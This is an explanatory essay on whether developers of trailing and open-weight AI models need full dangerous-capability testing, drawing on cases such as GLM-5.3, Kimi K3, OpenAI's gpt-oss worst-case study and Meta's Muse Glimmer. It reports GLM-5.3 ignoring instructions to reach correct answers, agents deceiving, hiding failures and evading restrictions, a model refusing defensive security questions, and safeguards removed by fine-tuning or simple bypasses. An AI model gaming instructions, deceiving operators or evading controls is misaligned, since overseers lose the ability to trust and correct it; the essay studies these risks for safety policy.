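So far, the evidence on trailing models shows disobedience but no escapes. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code it had memorised, but the model repeatedly output it anyway to reach correct answers. According to The Straits Times, Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. There was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control, whereas American companies had seen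 incidents with rogue agents.

This partly supports the case for light testing. If the ability to escape comes mainly with frontier capability, a model far behind may still be too weak to escape. But people may also watch trailing models less closely, and GLM-5.3's results show that disobedience and skill can grow together. GLM-5.3 ignored Irregular's instructions and also achieved the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model in simulated attacks. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so Z.ai's next models may well continue to follow the leaders.

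### Safeguards without capability tests

Preventing many of these harms requires better safeguards and monitoring, and full dangerous capability tests would help little. To find out whether a chatbot gives bad advice to people in distress, a developer needs to test how it answers them and watch for problems after release. The developer would learn nothing about this from a laboratory trial on virus recovery. The same is true of most everyday accidents, so a large number of users is by itself a poor reason for full testing.

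The reply works less well where the right safeguard depends on what the model can do, as with misuse filters. GLM-5.2 refused blunt requests for help with an attack but did not refuse the work of building an exploit. A capability test on exploit building would have shown Z.ai that this skill was worth guarding, and the logs would have shown that the model never refused.

Z.ai behaved differently with its next model, GLM-5.3. It delayed releasing the weights because the model was good at finding and exploiting flaws, and planned to strengthen its controls in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Knowing about the capability changed what the company did, but it was not enough, since Anthropic could still get past GLM-5.3's safeguards with relatively simple techniques.

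Another example is a company that lets a model run programs as an agent, and has to decide how securely to isolate it, which permissions to give it and how closely to watch it. Ordinary isolation may be enough for a model that can't exploit a known flaw, but one that can move through a network in several steps needs much stronger barriers. Help Net Security quotes Irregular's advice to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access, and to treat misbehaviour more seriously the better the model is at cyberattacks. An operator can follow the second recommendation only if someone has measured how good the model is at cyberattacks.

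A developer could avoid some capability tests by assuming its model is dangerous. If it keeps the model on its own servers and blocks all advanced requests about cyberattacks and dangerous biology, it has less need to know exactly how much the model could have helped. But ordinary users would lose some legitimate help. Claude Fable 5 refused every Cybench attempt, though security professionals also use such challenges, and refused five of 93 attempts at purely defensive questions. The developer would still have to pay skilled people to attack its filters, because if a filter fails, users can get whatever help the model is able to give.

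## Whether open weights call for full tests

The fourth premise of the case for light testing is that a developer can correct a mistake after release. This is largely true for a hosted model. Publishing the weights removes most ways to correct a mistake, because filters and account monitoring work only while a model runs on servers its developer controls. Later tests can still warn defenders, but only a test before release can change the decision to publish.

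### What a developer gives up

Developers cannot recall weights that other people have copied. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open weights, accepts that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

The developer also loses the safeguards on its own service once someone runs the weights on other hardware, as The Next Web points out. The model's own refusals remain at first, but further training can remove them. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers there and at FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the researcher Steph Guerra calls removing these safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost".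 An open model's accessible capability is therefore close to its full capability, and a test that leaves the refusals in place will underestimate it.

A developer that releases its model's weights also loses the ability to monitor what people do with the model on their own computers. Criminals can misuse hosted models too, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions a recent revelation that Claude was used in ways that could support work on biological weapons. But a company that hosts its model can search its records and close accounts.

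The model can also become more capable after release. Z.ai more than doubled its exploit-building score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 by changing only the later stages of training. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another skilled team could have attempted the same. A test of GLM-5.2 as released would not have shown how much it could improve. Better tools may have a similar effect. The security expert Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), believes that an open-weight model from 2025 could break into most networks if someone built the right software around it, but he gives no test results to support this.

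A mistake does more harm the longer it lasts. In the earlier example, a trailing model without safeguards added 11 attacks per decade, or 1.1 a year. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after a month, the expected harm is about 0.09 attacks. With open weights, the extra harm continues until attackers could have got equal help elsewhere. If that takes eight months, the expected harm is about 0.73 attacks, or eight times as much.

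This calculation partly favours trailing developers, because newer open models soon overtake theirs, which limits the harm from a mistake. But it holds only if the next developer would have released an equal model regardless, and that isn't true if each developer justifies its release by pointing to the others.

A developer can keep some ability to correct mistakes by hosting a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, as The Wire China reports, and released the weights 11 days later. A longer interval would have given the British and American institutes time to test for more than cyber capabilities, and Moonshot could still have kept the weights private if the results were bad.

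### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The best example of testing before an open release is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in August 2025. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card. It was less capable than o3, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, so OpenAI's position was roughly that of a developer behind the frontier.

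Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, estimated how dangerous a highly capable attacker could make the larger model. They assumed the attacker had machine learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then fine-tuned the model as this attacker would, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

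OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, OpenAI trained it to use a web browser and gave it questions from public and internal collections. The model had been weakest in early experiments at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI had o3 insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cyber skills, OpenAI trained a separate version on 264 hacking challenges, gave it a browser and a command line, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

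They compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, they also compared them with those of the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table combines their findings with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
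|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the stages of a biological attack | About 20% | Above | Below | Within the margin of error |
| Hands-on biological knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Significantly above |
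| Professional hacking challenges | None | – | 3 points below | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks, without hints | None | – | Both 0% | Not compared |

The model card puts o3 ahead of gpt-oss on the second test, probably because OpenAI tested slightly different versions of the model. A one-point difference means little, whichever model is ahead.

In the first row, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer the questions. After retraining, it scored above the expert baseline. A developer that ran a light test on only the released version would have seen a safe result, even though an attacker could have removed the refusals with some extra training.

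Retraining helped much less with cyberattacks. The original model never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It usually failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise its scores, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. That might be feasible for someone searching open-source code offline, but so many attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

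SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. On these, the retrained model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Three outside reviewers (SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) also assessed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

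OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model was below "High" in both areas and that publishing it would add little to the biological help available from other open models. Wallace and colleagues describe their results as noisy. They used fairly little training data and simple tools, and someone with better tools might get more out of the model. They also didn't retrain the other open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

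Supporters of light testing would have predicted that a model weaker than o3 would add little risk, as this one did. But OpenAI established that by testing heavily. It couldn't have learned from the model's general scores how the model would perform in biology without its refusals, or that extra cyber training would make so little difference.

### How the baseline moved

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the study, and both were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss in biology. This changed the baseline, so the added risk of gpt-oss fell even though the model itself stayed the same.

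Open models have since gone well beyond that baseline. In OpenAI's study, no model could complete an attack unaided on any of the five simulated networks. About a year later, Kimi K3 had completed an attack on a different simulated network, and GLM-5.3 could turn known software flaws into working exploits. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the UK-led International AI Safety Report has warned that future open-weight releases are likely to help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments.

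A developer repeating the study in late 2026 would therefore find it easier to show that its model adds little to existing open models, but harder to show that the model is safe, because some of those open models may be dangerous themselves. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this problem and recommend also considering absolute risk, in case a series of open releases reaches a dangerous level of risk without any one release adding much.

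### What developers published about their 2026 releases

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, found that developers' safety practices differ greatly and that they have no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish weights. The table shows what is known about seven releases from 2026. As before, "not checked" is not evidence about the developer.

| Open-weight model | Dangerous capability results from its developer | Tests by others |
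|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | None found | CAISI: cyber |
| GLM-5.2 | No cyber results, according to CAISI; biology not checked | UK AISI and CAISI: cyber; SaferAI: cyber and biology |
| Kimi K3 | Not checked | UK AISI and CAISI: cyber |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber scores; biology not checked | Anthropic and Irregular: cyber |
| Muse Glimmer | Six biology and chemistry benchmarks, a further set of tests on attackers' bottlenecks, and ratings for three risk areas | Not checked |
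| Muse Spark Open | Meta says it passed the company's release criteria | Not checked |
| Mistral Large 4 | Not checked | Not checked |

No result in the table is known to come from a developer that repeated OpenAI's study, but those marked "not checked" might.

Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August, is the best documented of the seven. It has 30 billion parameters and runs on a good home computer. Meta did not consider it a frontier model under its own framework, because it is generally weaker than Muse Spark, but assessed it anyway as a precaution. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, which reproduces Meta's model card, lists the model's scores beside those of two models of similar size and the much larger Kimi K3.

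| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology methods (MBCT) | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Weapons-related biology (WMDP) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| Weapons-related chemistry (WMDP) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
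| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Meta concluded that the model was unlikely to enable new threats. It also ran the set of tests on the obstacles that stop real attackers and rated the risk in chemistry and biology as moderate or lower. It did not separately assess cyberattacks or loss of control, but inferred the same rating for them from Muse Spark's. This approach takes much less work than OpenAI's, and it still tests directly for the danger that Muse Spark's results showed was most serious.

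The evidence in Muse Glimmer's model card has two weaknesses for an open release. First, the card mentions no attempt to retrain the model for harmful tasks, so the scores may understate what an attacker could achieve. Second, Muse Glimmer and Kimi K3 score almost the same on ProtocolQA. If Meta used the same 108 questions that OpenAI adapted for its own version, the gap of 1.7 points is about two questions. Muse Glimmer's 80.2% is also slightly above the 79% that METR's template gives for human experts. Under that template, a developer with such a score would have to run full tests, however far behind the frontier it was.

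Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta released on 15 October, is a harder case. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*, the company gave it extra safety training because people can modify open models and run them independently. But the hosted Muse Spark had needed safeguards to bring its chemical and biological risk down from "high". Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* also describes how the company protects the model's weights, but those practices serve no purpose once anyone can download the weights.

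Extra safety training reduces the risk of an open model only if attackers can't undo it, and the Waterloo researchers defeated such training in every model they tried. Meta may have weakened the dangerous ability itself in the open version, or tested the model after removing its refusals, but neither Mint nor The Standard's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* mentions either step. Until Meta publishes results from such work, outsiders have little reason to assume the open version's risk is as low as the hosted one's.

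Meta seems to treat distance from the frontier as a reason to publish a model's weights. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed, partly for security reasons, and offers open alternatives. The models whose release Meta cannot reverse are therefore its less advanced ones.

### The benefits of open weights

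Heavier testing before release also delays models that many people use for good purposes. Microsoft organised the July 2026 letter to argue for those uses. An early copy of the letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, has 25 signatories. CBS News counted more than 70, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

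The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions adapt good models without training their own, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They also argue that open models help safety because many researchers can look for flaws and develop safeguards. Closed models, they say, can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and an attack on one of a few large providers could affect everyone who relies on it.

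The strongest argument for open weights is that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and respond. CBS News reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models during the July breach because closed models had blocked its investigation.

The signatories oppose a ban on open weights and early restrictions, but they speak favourably of rigorous evaluation and of attempts to break models before attackers do. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If that means harm that has already happened, the protections would come too late for the model that caused it, though they could still apply to later ones. If a convincing test result counts as demonstrating harm, developers need to run the tests first.

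Anthropic did not sign. It supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, but does not say what should happen to models that do. A developer that wants to rely on this distinction has to find out whether its model has dangerous capabilities.

Removing the last filter between a model and an attacker also matters less if other obstacles remain. Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step towards a biological attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She recommends defences at several points, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting misuse early. These would work against attackers using any model, including models that are already public. But she says it is very hard to test how far a model could help with the whole process,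 so a developer cannot assume that the other obstacles will hold.

### The burden on small developers

Few small companies could repeat OpenAI's study. It used OpenAI's own training software, data that takes experts to collect, and methods meant to match an attacker with a very large computing budget. Even OpenAI said it did not have the capacity to retrain every model in the comparison. If regulators required all this for every open release, they would probably leave open-weight AI to a few large companies, which is the outcome the letter's signatories fear.

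The study's results suggest a cheaper test. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. A small developer could do both, run the relevant benchmarks, and pay for specialised training only if the scores came close to a danger level. RAND's experience suggests the first step costs little.

This shortcut may work less well for some models. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively before release, so further training could bring out little more ability. A less thoroughly trained model could improve much more, as GLM-5.2's successor did. The developer of such a model would need to leave a wider safety margin or attempt some specialised training itself.

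Developers could also share the work. The letter's signatories want governments to invest in common datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. If a public institute ran the same tests on the leading open models after removing their refusals, each new developer would have to retrain only its own model.

### One more open model

Once an equally capable open model is public, a trailing developer can still argue that its own release gives attackers nothing new. This is the strongest form of marginal risk reasoning, because attackers can already download the other model and nobody can withdraw it or put new safeguards on it.

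But the argument holds only if, in every risk area, the most help an attacker could get from the new model is no greater than the most they could get from open models already available. If the new model offers more help in even one area, it adds risk, even if it offers less on average.

OpenAI's results nearly met this standard. No open model was consistently best in biology, but gpt-oss was significantly better than its open competitors at finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols. OpenAI could reasonably call the added risk small, but not zero.

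The models must also be practical substitutes. Kimi K3 beat Muse Glimmer on all six of Meta's tests, but K3's weights take up terabytes, while Muse Glimmer runs on a home computer. Someone who wants to hide their requests from a hosting company might not be able to run K3. That person's existing alternatives are models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and Muse Glimmer beat both on ProtocolQA and on weapons-related biology.

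Random error makes the comparison harder. If a new model is exactly as capable as an existing one and developers compare them on six independent tests, the chance that the new one scores lower on all six is (1/2)⁶, or under 2%, ignoring ties. A rule that rejected any model with a higher score on even one test would therefore reject almost every equally capable model. A sensible rule would allow slightly higher scores, but if each release may exceed the last by two points, ten releases could raise scores by 20 points.

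Comparing every new model with the same fully tested, safe reference model would prevent this. But the developer would still need to remove the new model's refusals and compare the two models in each risk area.
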